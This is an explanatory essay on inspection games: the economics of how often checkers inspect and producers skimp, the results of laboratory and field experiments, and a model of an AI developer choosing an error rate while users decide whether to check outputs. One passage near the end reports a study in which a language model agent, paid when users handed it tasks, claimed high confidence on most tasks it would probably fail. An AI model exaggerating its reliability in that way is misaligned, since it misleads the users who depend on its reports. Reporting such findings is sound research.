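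Several producers may also share one checker. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe work by Avenhaus and Kilgour on an inspector who must allocate her effort between two inspectees. If each extra hour of inspection adds more to the chance of detection than the hour before, she should pick one inspectee at random and spend all her time on that one. If each extra hour adds less, she should divide her time between them. A low average level of checking can therefore mean light checks on everybody or thorough checks on a few.

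### Who tosses a coin?

John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that mixed equilibria do not require anyone to decide at random, a result now called the purification theorem. If each player's payoffs differ slightly in ways the others cannot see, each player can make a definite choice, and the population as a whole still behaves almost exactly as the mixed equilibrium predicts.

Suppose users' costs of checking are spread evenly between 0.90 and 1.10, and each user knows only her own. If producers skimp with probability s, accepting an output unchecked costs a user 10s on average. She checks only if her cost of checking is below 10s, so no user randomises. For producers to be indifferent, a quarter of users still have to check. These are the users with costs below 0.95, so 10s must equal 0.95, which gives a skimping rate of 9.5%. This rate approaches the basic game's 10% as the differences between users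 shrink. Similarly, small private differences in what producers save by skimping can explain the skimping rate without any producer randomising.

The checking rate is then the share of people whose private costs make checking worthwhile. Spengler defends this interpretation, citing studies of tax evasion and insurance fraud that use mixed strategies to represent shares of a population or frequencies of an activity.

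The result requires the differences between users to be private. If producers can tell which users check, perhaps because experts ask more technical questions, they can take more care with those users and less with everyone else.

Penalties also deter skimping when users' checking costs differ widely. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 4, a quarter of users have costs below 1, so the equilibrium is still 25% checking and 10% skimping. If the penalty F doubles to 16, only the eighth of users with costs below 0.50 need to check, and skimping falls to 5%. With the narrow range of costs, the same increase would have cut skimping only from 9.5% to 9.25%. Wide differences are probably common, since a check may take an expert seconds and a novice an hour. Where they exist, Tsebelis's claim that penalties have no effect on crime is too strong.

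### A checklist

Anyone about to use c = g/F and s = k/L can go through these questions first.

| Question | Typical sign | What to expect if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can the checker commit to a rate, or is she patient and large enough to influence producers? | Checks go on although almost none finds a fault | Checking near g/F and almost no skimping |
| Does she earn money from faults and set her rate with producers' reactions in mind? | Checking falls when the reward rises | More skimping |
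| Does the producer's penalty change her own payoff? | She keeps fines, or pays for disputes | A heavier penalty reduces skimping if she gains from it and increases skimping if she pays for it |
| Do checks miss many faults? | Faults turn up later in outputs that passed a check | Higher rates of both checking and skimping, and no deterrence if dF is below g |
| Is the planned change large? | F is close to g, or k is close to L, or producers have several ways to skimp | A jump to a different equilibrium |
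| Do the costs of checking differ widely between users, or rise with each check? | Mostly experts check, or people check only what is easy | Heavier penalties reduce skimping |
| Will the two sides deal with each other again? | Good quality with little checking | Less skimping than k/L |
| Does a third party's choice affect the outcome? | An offence needs a partner, or producers share one checker | Effects that depend on who pays the penalty, so solve the game with everyone in it |

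## How people play inspection games in experiments and in the field

The basic game makes the odd prediction that a heavier penalty reduces checking but not skimping. This is easy to test in a laboratory, where an experimenter can pay people according to the outcome, change only the penalty, and count how often they check and skimp.

### Thieves and inspectors in Leipzig

Rauhut and Junker ran this test at the University of Leipzig with 196 subjects, who first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half became inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer paired two potential thieves at random and gave each of them an inspector. Stealing earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and paid 10 if it uncovered a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other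 half.

The formulas predict an inspection rate of 5/6, or 83%, under the low punishment and 5/25, or 20%, under the high one. The predicted theft rate is 5/10, or 50%, under both. One group of subjects played with the low punishment first, and another with the high punishment first. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 round-by-round averages in each condition.

| | Theft predicted | Theft observed | Inspection predicted | Inspection observed |
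|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1:** low punishment first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| **Group 1:** then high punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| **Group 2:** high punishment first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| **Group 2:** then low punishment | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Inspectors did inspect less when the punishment was high, but the midpoints of these ranges differed by only 10 to 17 percentage points, compared with a predicted 63. Theft was about 20 points lower under the high punishment, although the predicted change was zero.

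This matters most for uncaught thefts, which the formulas predict should rise from 8% of opportunities to 40% under the heavier punishment. Multiplying the midpoints of the observed rates gives about 28% under the lighter punishment and 25% under the heavier one, so the predicted increase did not appear.

Under both punishments, inspection was closer to the prediction in the group that met that punishment second, after 15 rounds of practice, but theft was further from its prediction. One explanation is that inspectors were still adjusting to the thieves' behavior when the experiment ended. Rauhut (2009) reports a very similar experiment in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, also with 196 subjects, and finds that people learn only slowly in this situation. The two articles probably use the same data, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

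The theory also predicts that if inspectors earn more from catching thieves, they will inspect as often as before and theft will fall. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 subjects. Theft fell, but inspectors also inspected more. Rauhut distinguishes a strategic incentive effect, in which a player's payoffs change the other player's behaviour, from an own-incentive effect, in which they change the player's own behaviour. The subjects showed both effects, although the basic game contains only the strategic one.

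Higashida (2019), in *Burden of Inspection Costs and Effectiveness of Environmental Regulations*, found similarly mixed results in a game between polluters and an environmental authority. Authorities inspected less when inspections cost more, although in the basic game the cost of inspection should affect only the violation rate. In another treatment, polluters who falsely reported clean production had to pay for the inspection that exposed them. This makes violations riskier for the polluter and inspections cheaper for the authority, so violations and inspections should both become less frequent. Polluters complied more often, but the inspection rate did not change significantly.

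### Why people respond to their own payoffs

Most of the Leipzig subjects chose the better action given what the others were doing, but a large minority did not. In group 1, inspectors checked about 52% of the time under the low punishment. Stealing then gained 1.9 points on average, and about 60% of subjects stole. Under the high punishment, inspectors checked about 36% of the time, stealing lost about 4 points on average, and about 60% of subjects did not steal.

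In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this pattern into an equilibrium concept called quantal response equilibrium. People choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, but they don't always choose the best one. Each side's expected payoffs depend on how the other side actually plays, including its mistakes.

Suppose each extra point of expected payoff raises the odds of choosing an action by 16%, a figure picked to give rates roughly like those in Leipzig. Under the low punishment, the equilibrium is then 57% theft and 53% inspection. We can check this in two steps:

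- When inspectors check 53% of the time, stealing earns 5 − 0.53 × 6 = 1.8 points more than not stealing. The odds of stealing are 1.16 to the power 1.8, or about 1.3 to 1, which is 57%.
- When 57% of subjects steal, inspecting earns 0.57 × 10 − 5 = 0.7 points more than not inspecting. The odds of inspecting are about 1.1 to 1, which is 53%.

Under the high punishment, the same calculation gives 30% theft and 43% inspection. Both rates fall, as they did in the laboratory.

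Heavier punishment reduces theft because of how inspectors behave when they are indifferent. In the mixed equilibrium, an indifferent inspector may inspect at any rate, so inspection can drop from 83% to 20% while theft stays at 50%. Inspectors who make mistakes inspect half of the time when indifferent, and less than half only if inspecting loses money on average, which requires a theft rate below 50%. A heavier punishment therefore cannot push inspection below half without also reducing theft. Wide private differences in checking costs have the same effect, for the same mathematical reason.

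Impulse balance equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten and colleagues developed, is based on hindsight instead of mistakes. After each round, a player compares what he earned with what the other action would have earned. If the other action would have earned more, he feels an impulse to switch to it, in proportion to the difference. In this game, actual losses count twice as much as missed gains. The two rates are in equilibrium when each player's impulses to switch from one action to the other balance his impulses to switch back.

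Under the high punishment in Leipzig, a caught thief is 20 points worse off than if he had not stolen, a loss that counts double, as 40. A subject who did not steal and was not inspected missed a gain of 5. If a third of subjects steal and inspectors check a fifth of the time, the impulses toward and away from stealing balance, because 1/3 × 1/5 × 40 equals 2/3 × 4/5 × 5. The inspectors' impulses balance at the same rates. Under the low punishment, the equilibrium is 69% theft and 53% inspection. With no adjustable number, this approach gets the low-punishment rates and the fall in theft roughly right. But it predicts that inspection will fall to 20%, much lower than the observed rates.

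Rauhut and Junker looked for an explanation by running computer simulations of players who knew only their own payoffs and experience. Without random errors, the rates swung up and down but averaged close to the mixed equilibrium, which supports the idea that people could reach it by trial and error. The researchers then added errors. Errors only in players' estimates of what the other side would do could not reproduce the laboratory results, but errors in the whole decision could reproduce them when chance and calculation had about equal weight. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. However, the equal weighting comes from one experiment, and people with more practice or more money at stake might make fewer errors.

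### Employers and workers

Nosenzo and co-authors tested the formulas for fines and bonuses in a laboratory employment game. In theory, either a fine for shirking or a bonus for working should cut inspection from 75% to 37.5%. Shirking should fall from 40% to 20% with the fine but rise to 70% with the bonus, because employers avoid inspections that might require them to pay the bonus. In the experiment, fines did reduce shirking, but bonuses increased it only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. The own-incentive effect is a likely reason, because a bonus also makes working more attractive to the worker, which counteracts the effect of employers' reluctance to inspect.

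Many employers decide for themselves whom to punish or reward. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) studied such decisions in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, with 89 pairs of subjects who stayed together for at least 70 rounds. A worker saved 15 points by shirking but lost a 20-point wage if the employer found out. Each inspection cost the employer 15 points. In the one-round equilibrium, the employer therefore inspects 75% of the time and the worker shirks 75% of the time.

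In four of the five treatments, the employer could spend up to 5 points after each round to punish or reward the worker, who lost or gained three times as much. A selfish employer facing a single round would never spend these points, so the prediction is the same in every treatment.

| What the employer could do | Inspection | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither punish nor reward | 70% | 46% |
| Punish, but only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
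| Punish at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Reward, but only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Reward at any time | 32% | 15% |

Even without punishments or rewards, workers shirked much less than predicted. Employers inspected more over time, settling at a rate of about 75% in the last third of the experiment. At the average rates, an employer would have earned about 6 points more per round by not inspecting, but frequent inspections make more sense in a long relationship. If the two sides chose independently, employers earned about 22.5 points per round, compared with 15 in the one-round equilibrium. They behaved somewhat like the patient checker who keeps inspecting to influence what the producer does next, although they deterred far less shirking than that theory allows.

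Rewards worked best when employers could give them without inspecting first. Employers who had not inspected rewarded 95% of the workers who had worked, usually with the maximum amount. They could do this because they learned from their own earnings whether the worker had shirked, and an inspection only added proof. A checker who cannot recognise good work without checking it could not use rewards this way.

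Punishments seem to have worked mainly as a threat. In the treatment that allowed them only after an inspection, workers caught shirking shirked again in the next round 50% of the time if the employer took no action and 48% if she imposed the maximum punishment. Yet shirking was lower overall than in the treatment without punishments. Employers kept the gains from punishments but shared the gains from rewards with workers.

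### When checkers have nothing to gain

In all of these games, the checker earns something by catching an offender or loses something by missing one. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied enforcers with no such stake. In their preregistered online experiment, 675 participants played one round in groups of three. One member of each group could take money intended for the German Red Cross. Another, the monitor, chose a detection probability between 25% and 85%, and higher probabilities cost more. The possible offender saw the size of the sanction but not the detection probability. Depending on the treatment, a computer, the monitor or the third member had chosen the sanction.

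Higher sanctions made offenders take the money less often. The researchers' estimates imply that, when the third player set the sanction, an offender who expected weak monitoring took the money 74% of the time at a sanction of 100 points and 32% of the time at 1,300. This is more evidence against the claim that penalties don't change offenders' behaviour.

But contrary to the inspection game's prediction, monitors checked more at higher sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction, though not when a computer had drawn it at random. Their payoffs help explain this, because they paid for monitoring and earned nothing from a detection. A purely selfish monitor would therefore always choose the lowest monitoring probability. Those who chose more must have cared about the donation or about punishing the offender, and such people may see a harsh sanction as a reason to take enforcement seriously.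 The result therefore limits the theory's prediction to checkers with a material stake, but provides little evidence about a user who checks to avoid a loss.

Offenders did not notice the connection. The researchers asked them what detection probability they expected at each possible sanction and paid them for correct answers. About a third expected more monitoring at higher sanctions, a third expected less, and the rest expected no change or gave no clear pattern. On average, the probability they expected barely changed with the sanction. This weakens the mixed equilibrium's assumption that producers respond to the actual checking rate. People can learn that rate over many rounds, but in a single round they have to guess it.

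A payment for catching offenders does motivate enforcers. In *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?* (Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues, 2022), enforcers could pay 50 points for a 50% chance of detecting a theft. More of them paid when they would receive the fine than when it went to charity. Potential thieves saw the enforcer's decision before making their own, and the risk of detection deterred them slightly more when the enforcer received the fine, although the expected penalty was the same. So who receives a penalty may affect behaviour in a way that none of the standard formulas includes.

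Other experiments leave out the human checker and test only how offenders respond to penalties. In *Tax policy levers and taxpayer decision-making*, Fedeli, Bloise and Costarelli (2026) had subjects act as taxpayers for 45 rounds. Higher penalties made full honesty more likely, but taxpayers were less honest just after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who shelter in a fresh crater because they think a second shell will not land there. If checkers choose at random, a recent check does not change the chance of another, so producers who think this way misjudge the checking rate.

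The evidence on penalties is mixed. Hörisch and Strassmair (2008), in *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, also let subjects steal from each other, and varied both the probability and the severity of punishment. Comparing different groups, they found more theft where deterrents were stronger, except when the deterrents were very strong. Only the selfish subjects responded as deterrence theory predicts. This result contradicts Becker's account, but it doesn't support Tsebelis either, because nobody in the experiment could respond to the thieves by inspecting less. It suggests that a mild penalty can worsen the behavior of people who would have behaved well without one.

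### Tax offices, regulators and police

Field evidence has the advantage of real stakes and experienced players. In 1982, Italy made some forms of tax evasion a crime with a law known as "handcuffs to the dodgers". Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, describe why it failed. Prosecutors received hundreds of thousands of complaints about unpaid withholding tax alone, many of them about small or formal violations. The courts could not handle the caseload, many cases passed their legal time limit, and very few evaders went to prison. Governments also declared at least 26 tax amnesties after 1973.

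Chiarini and Marzano argue that the state never really imposed the penalty. If they are right, the episode does not prove that heavy penalties fail to deter. In the basic game, F is the loss a caught evader actually expects, allowing for the chance that the case collapses or an amnesty cancels it. A prison sentence that almost nobody serves adds little to F. If F stays below the gain from evading, even auditing everyone deters nobody. The flood of cases probably also made each successful prosecution more expensive, which discourages enforcement.

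Chiarini and Marzano also reject Tsebelis's result for tax evasion on theoretical grounds, because the tax office collects the fines. But their Italian evidence is a history of one law with no comparison group, so it cannot show how much evasion there would have been if the courts had been able to handle the cases.

The puzzle is reversed in environmental regulation, where many firms comply even though inspections are rare. Winston Harrington proposed in 1988 that firms comply because regulators can inspect past violators more often, so a firm that is caught once faces closer supervision. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested his model in a laboratory. Compliance responded less sharply than the model predicts, and a simple model of imperfect rationality accounted for the difference. The Leipzig inspectors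 also responded too weakly, so this may be a general feature of how people play these games.

Traffic police respond to their own incentives. Baumann and colleagues cite work by Michael Makowsky and Thomas Stratmann, who found that American police issued more traffic tickets when their town was short of money, and that the roads became safer. Similarly, in Rauhut's experiment, inspections rose and thefts fell when inspectors were better paid.

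Field studies of crime and punishment disagree. Rauhut and Junker list three that found an effect of punishment and three that found none. A basic difficulty is that researchers usually see only detected offences. With the original numbers from the basic game, users check 25% of outputs and producers skimp on 10%, so users catch faults in 2.5%. If the penalty doubles and Tsebelis is right, checking halves, skimping stays at 10%, and users catch faults in 1.25% of outputs. If checking instead stays at 25% and skimping halves, users also catch faults in 1.25%. The records of detected faults are the same in both cases, although producers skimp half as often in the second.

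Researchers could tell the two cases apart if they also knew the checking rate, but enforcers seldom publish it. They could also audit a random sample, which would uncover offences that normally stay hidden and give a good estimate of the skimping rate. But because researchers set the rate of these audits in advance, the results can't show how the tax office would have responded to a new penalty. To separate the theories, researchers would need random audits and a record of the office's ordinary audits, both from before and after the penalty changed.

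Penalties also rarely change in isolation. Friehe and colleagues point to American drug policy in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the authorities increased both punishments and enforcement. If offences fall after such a campaign, either change could be responsible, and if they rise, the rise may have caused the campaign. Buechel and Muehlheusser argue that when an authority can observe only how many offenders its inspectors detect, a higher expected punishment can reduce how much monitoring it can demand from them, which may weaken deterrence.

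### Using the formulas for real people

In laboratory experiments, checkers who gain by catching faults check less when the penalty rises, which is the direction the theory predicts. The experiments do not support the claim that producers ignore their own penalties. A heavier penalty should therefore reduce both checking and skimping.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In the Leipzig experiment, inspection changed by between a sixth and a quarter as much as the formula predicts. If the same proportion held in the basic game, doubling F would cut checking from 25% to about 22% or 23%, instead of 12.5%. This rough adjustment comes from one 30-round experiment, and people who have years to adapt may move closer to the formula.

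## Letting the AI developer choose the error rate

In the basic game, a producer who takes care never makes a fault. But an AI system still gets some answers wrong when its developer takes every precaution, and it gets more wrong when the developer saves money. So the developer chooses an error rate (e), the share of outputs that are faulty before anyone checks them.

We can build the AI case in three steps. First, the developer chooses between two levels of care. Next, it can choose any error rate it is willing to pay for. Finally, users can also see the AI's accuracy before they decide whether to check its output. The numbers in this model were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not measurements of any real company.

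Reyniers and Tapiero (1995), in *Contract design and the control of quality in a conflictual environment*, study an earlier, industrial version of this problem, in which a supplier decides how much effort to put into quality and a manufacturer decides whether to inspect the incoming materials. They look for contract terms, such as penalties for defective units, that lead the two firms to cooperate. Most chatbot users never negotiate such terms, so the game model takes the developer's penalty as given, whatever its source.

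### Two levels of care

Suppose full care gives an error rate of a = 1%, skimping gives b = 10%, and skimping saves the developer g = $0.018 per output. Developers face choices of roughly this kind. In December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI stopped automatically passing free users' complicated questions to its more powerful models and answered them with its cheapest model by default.

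A check costs the user k = 1 and reveals a share d = 80% of faults. Each fault she misses costs her L = 50, and each fault she catches costs the developer F = 1. A check therefore saves her deL on average, and it is worth its cost only if the error rate is above

k/(dL) = 1/(0.8 × 50) = 2.5%.

This is the checking threshold. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) derives the same rule for readers of research papers. They trust a paper without checking it if the chance that it is wrong is below the cost of a check divided by the damage from a wrong result. Kuhle's main version assumes perfect checks, and allowing for imperfect ones puts d into the formula.

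The threshold lies between the developer's two error rates, so no fixed pair of actions is stable. In the mixed equilibrium, the average error rate has to equal the threshold:

a + s(b − a) = k/(dL).

With these numbers, the skimping rate s is 0.015/0.09, or about 17%. The checking rate has to leave the developer indifferent. Skimping adds nine faults to every hundred outputs, and each of them costs the developer F if a user checks the output and the check works. The saving and the expected loss are equal when

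c = g/(dF(b − a)) = 0.018/0.072 = 25%.

Users thus check a quarter of outputs, and only 2% of their checks find a fault. In this equilibrium that share is always k/L, however good the checks are, because the average check must recover exactly its cost. Users also miss faults in 2% of all outputs. A user loses 1.25 per output on average, whether she checks everything or nothing.

If k halves, the error rate falls to 1.25% and the checking rate stays at 25%. If g halves because a technical advance has made full care cheaper, the checking rate falls to 12.5% and the error rate stays at 2.5%. Users then catch fewer faults, so the share of outputs with faults they miss rises from 2% to 2.25%.

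The equilibrium exists only when k is between 0.4 and 4. A check can save at most 0.8 × 10% × 50 = 4 on average, so if k is above 4, nobody checks, the developer always skimps, and 10% of outputs are faulty. If k is below 0.4, a check is worthwhile even at an error rate of 1%, so everyone checks. The developer then always takes care, since skimping would save it 0.018 but lose it 0.072. In the basic game, users don't always check a producer who always takes care if checks have any cost, because such a producer makes no errors for them to find.

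Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply a similar two-action game to a pair of AI systems, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that may have the answers examined. As in the basic game, each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, but their version also penalizes the auditor for false alarms. With an audit cost of 1 and a reward of 50 for catching a bad answer, their formula gives 2% bad answers. An additional penalty of 1 for auditing a good answer raises this to 3.9%. A user can likewise waste time doubting correct answers, and the single number k accounts for this only if it includes that time.

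Agarwal and colleagues also warn that systems adjusted gradually by training generally do not settle into the mixed equilibrium. If developers and users also adjust gradually, the checking rate observed in one month may be far from 25%, even if the payoffs are exactly those above.

### Any error rate the developer will pay for

A real developer has more than two settings to choose from, because it can adjust accuracy by degrees. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, on 10 January 2026 and made another small reduction on 3 February. OpenAI says it adjusts these defaults periodically to balance answer quality against speed. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, mention better data and more testing as other ways to improve accuracy, and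 a developer can vary these by degrees too.

Suppose, then, that the developer can have any error rate e at a cost of A/e per output. Halving the error rate doubles the cost. With A = 0.000125, an error rate of 2.5% costs half a cent per output and 1.25% costs one cent. The developer wants the lowest total of this cost and its expected penalty, which is

A/e + cdFe.

Lowering the error rate slightly adds A/e² to the first term and takes cdF off the second, for each unit of reduction. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

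c = A/(dFe²).

Users face the same choice as before, so the error rate must still equal the checking threshold of 2.5%. Putting 2.5% into the formula gives a checking rate of 0.000125/(0.8 × 0.025²), which is again 25%. The developer no longer randomises but sets one error rate for all outputs, and only the users divide into those who check and those who don't.

The two versions agree at k = 1, but they give very different answers when the cost of a check changes.

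| Cost of a check (k) | Error rate in both versions | Checking with two levels of care | Checking with continuous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 7.5% | 25% | 2.8% |
| 2.00 | 5% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 1.00 | 2.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 1.25% | 25% | 100% |

The difference comes from how much the developer saves by allowing more errors. With two levels of care, each extra percentage point of errors saves it 0.2 cents, whatever the starting error rate. With the cost A/e, an extra point saves about 0.2 cents near an error rate of 2.5%, but about 0.8 cents near 1.25%. Four times as many users therefore have to check to keep the developer at the lower rate.

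The checking rate therefore doesn't depend on the checker's own costs only in the two-level case. Letting the developer choose the error rate continuously removes only half of what Hirshleifer and Rasmusen called payoff irrelevance. The user's costs now affect how often she checks, but the developer's costs and penalties still don't affect the error rate. If F doubles or A halves, the checking rate falls to 12.5% and the error rate stays at 2.5%.

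The quality of checks also has opposite effects on how often users check in the two versions. If d falls from 80% to 40%, the threshold rises to 5% in both. With two levels of care, users now check 50% of outputs, because each check deters half as much. With continuous choice, they check only 12.5%. Each check still deters half as much, but at an error rate of 5%, a quarter of the pressure is enough to keep the developer from cutting costs further.

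Here too, cheaper checks stop improving accuracy at some point. Once k is below 0.50, everyone checks and the developer's best error rate is 1.25%, so reducing k further only saves users money. When k is high, checking declines gradually as k rises instead of stopping at k = 4. Observing such a decline is therefore some evidence that the developer chooses its error rate from a continuous range.

Developers spend much of the cost of accuracy on data and training, before the system gives its first answer, so A, the cost of accuracy per output, is smaller when there are more outputs. A developer that serves ten times as many outputs may have a tenth of the cost per output, and the formula then gives a checking rate of 2.5% instead of 25%, with the same share of errors. Users may therefore check two equally accurate systems at very different rates.

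The fourfold increase in checking when k halves depends on the assumed cost curve A/e. If each halving of the error rate instead cost the developer the same fixed amount, halving k would only double checking, from 25% to 50%. Checking rises as k falls whenever each further improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, a natural assumption that De Chiara and colleagues also make. Estimating the size of the increase, however, requires knowledge of the developer's costs that outsiders rarely have.

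### When users can see the accuracy

So far accuracy has been hidden, meaning that a user can't see the developer's latest choice before she decides whether to check. She may know from experience roughly how often outputs are wrong, but if the developer lets errors rise, she reacts only afterwards. Making accuracy visible changes the order of moves. The developer now chooses first, knowing that users will respond to what they see.

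With two levels of care, users who see an error rate of 1% don't check, and all users who see 10% do. Skimping would save the developer 0.018 per output but cost it 0.08 in penalties, so it takes full care. Errors fall from 2.5% to 1%, and checking falls from 25% to zero. Users lose 0.50 per output instead of 1.25, and the developer is also slightly better off.

With continuous choice, the result is less favorable to users. The developer has no reason to go below the threshold, so it sets the error rate at or just under 2.5%, and nobody checks. At any higher rate everyone would check, and penalties would add at least two cents per output to its costs. Compared with hidden accuracy, faults that reach users rise from 2% of outputs to 2.5%, because nobody catches any. The average user is exactly as well off, since she saves on checks what she loses to the extra faults. The developer's total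 cost falls from one cent per output to half a cent.

| | Original numbers | k halves | Accuracy becomes cheaper (g or A halves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden, two levels** | 2.5% errors, 25% checking | 1.25% errors, 25% checking | 2.5% errors, 12.5% checking |
| **Hidden, continuous** | 2.5% errors, 25% checking | 1.25% errors, 100% checking | 2.5% errors, 12.5% checking |
| **Visible, two levels** | 1% errors, no checking | 1% errors, no checking | 1% errors, no checking |
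| **Visible, continuous** | 2.5% errors, no checking | 1.25% errors, no checking | 2.5% errors, no checking |

In the last row, making checks easier halves the error rate, even though nobody checks before or after the change. The developer keeps errors low because users would check if errors rose. A survey that found no checking would therefore provide little evidence about whether the ability to check matters.

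This pattern ends when checks take very little effort. As checking gets easier, staying under the threshold costs the developer more, and below k = 0.25 the developer does better to accept that everyone will check. The error rate then jumps from about 0.6% to 1.25%. Users are still safer, because their checks catch four in five errors, leaving undetected errors in only 0.25% of outputs.

De Chiara and colleagues find an even larger difference between hidden and visible accuracy. Their user is an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who may verify the AI's advice before acting on it. If the expert is liable for any harm and can't see how much the developer invests in accuracy, the developer invests nothing beyond the freely available technology, because it pays no damages and can't charge extra for hidden accuracy. If accuracy is visible, the developer can charge for it and invests the efficient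 amount.

The third step leaves out this effect on price, which could be large. With the numbers above, cutting errors from 2.5% to about 0.16% would cost the developer about seven cents more per output and save a user who doesn't check about $1.17. A developer that could charge for even a tenth of that saving would cut its error rate far below the threshold. The 2.5% result applies best to a service whose price doesn't depend on its accuracy, such as a free chatbot.

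In practice, users can partly observe accuracy. When OpenAI announced a more accurate default model in May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that the changes could increase people's reliance on it, as the third step predicts if users believe the announcement. Other changes are harder to notice. The January reduction in thinking time also lowered a longer setting by mistake, and OpenAI didn't correct this until 4 February. Gizmodo wrote "They're betting people won't notice" about the switch to a cheaper model.

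In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Only 10% thought that chatbots gave them enough to judge trustworthiness "to a very great extent", while 31% answered "quite a bit" and 43% "somewhat". People learn that errors happen, but it is doubtful that they could notice the error rate rising from 1% to 2.5%. Someone who reads 100 answers a month would see only one or two more mistakes, and might not recognise them.

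*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a market in which sellers publicly commit to an AI model and a price, then choose in each period how much effort to spend verifying the AI's outputs. Users can't see that effort. They also stay with a seller for many periods, so the seller has future income to protect, which the one-round model above leaves out.

Users may not learn how accurate an AI's answers are even if the developer reports the accuracy of each one. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows why, using a model in which an AI agent reports high or low confidence and then earns a fee if the user hands it the task. Honest reporting is never an equilibrium in this model. If users believed every report, they would blame bad luck when the agent failed after a confident report, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

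They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. They calculated that this behaviour destroyed 68% of the gains from handing tasks over. Most of that loss would remain even if the user understood exactly how the agent exaggerated, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed. The agent's payment depended on being used, so the experiment is a warning about self-reported accuracy under that incentive and weaker evidence about figures that an outside tester publishes.

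### Where the model could mislead

Users in the model can only check an output or accept it. In practice they can also ignore it, which matters most where checks are too expensive. When k is above 4, users in the model accept an error rate of 10% and lose 5 per output. Real users would do this only if a correct answer were worth more than about 5.60 to them. Otherwise they would leave, and the developer would have no outputs on which to save effort. Readers in Kuhle's model do have the third option, and they ignore authors with poor reputations, check those in the middle and trust the best.

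De Chiara and colleagues find the same three-way pattern. In their worked example, a liable expert verifies favourable advice only if the AI is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range she takes the safe course whatever the AI recommends, and above it she follows the advice unchecked. Experts may therefore not check an AI's output either because it is very reliable or because they ignore its advice.

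Kuhle also allows the cost of a check to rise. Readers have a fixed amount of attention, and as AI makes papers easier to write, each check takes time that could go to a growing number of other papers. In the limit, the share of papers that readers verify goes to zero. A fixed k suits a user who receives a stable number of AI outputs, but if that number doubles, her effective k may rise even though each check takes as long as before.

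L must be the loss borne by the person who decides whether to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and verify the result. In its main example, the worker loses 14 and the institution loses 26 when a task fails rather than succeeds. If an employee bears only half of L in the model above, her threshold is 5% instead of 2.5%. When accuracy is hidden and the developer can choose it continuously, she checks 6.25% of outputs instead of 25%, and the developer lets the error rate double.

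Catching an error is also worth less than the damage the error would do, because someone has to fix it. In Huang and colleagues' paper, the worker redoes the task and succeeds three times in four, so catching an error is worth at most 10.5 of the 14, minus the cost of redoing the work. Someone who estimates L from the damage alone will predict too much checking.

Outputs also don't all look alike to users. Suppose the system marks four fifths of its answers as confident and the rest as uncertain, with error rates of 1% and 8.5%, for an average of 2.5%. Users would check all of the uncertain answers and none of the others. They would catch 54% of all faults, compared with 16% if they spread the same number of checks at random. Targeted checking would therefore put more pressure on the developer with fewer checks.

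People separate wrong answers from right ones much less reliably than this. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw an uncertainty rating for each answer reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. Participants who saw no ratings, or a rating for each token (the word fragments that make up a language model's text), did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. If users checked faulty and correct outputs at rates in the ratio of 51 to 40, checking about 20% of all outputs would deter the developer as much as checking 25% at random.

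The prediction that cheaper accuracy brings no improvement depends on the user checking each output either fully or not at all. Suppose she can choose how thoroughly to check, and that finding a share x of faults costs her 3.125x² per output. With L, F and A as before, she still finds 20% of faults and the developer still sets an error rate of 2.5%. But if A halves, the error rate falls to about 2% and she checks less, finding 16% of faults. Huang and colleagues also let workers vary their effort, with the AI's accuracy fixed, but still find abrupt changes because workers must either hand over a task completely or not at all. A small difference in a worker's ability to verify can determine whether they check.

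Whether checking raises or lowers the developer's incentive to be accurate matters even more. In the model, the developer loses money when users catch faults, so checking encourages accuracy. In De Chiara and colleagues' paper, a liable developer pays for harm, which occurs when users miss faults. It invests less if it expects the expert to check, because her checks prevent some of that harm. Suppose the developer pays nothing for a fault that the user catches and 0.40 for one that she misses. If nobody checks, its best error rate is about 1.8%, which is below the threshold, so nobody wants to check. If everyone checks, its best error rate is about 4%, which is above the threshold, so everyone wants to check. Both outcomes are stable, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one will occur.

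The model also assumes each output has a single user, but people who share an output may leave the checking to each other. It compares equilibria without describing how long users and developers take to move between them as error rates fall.

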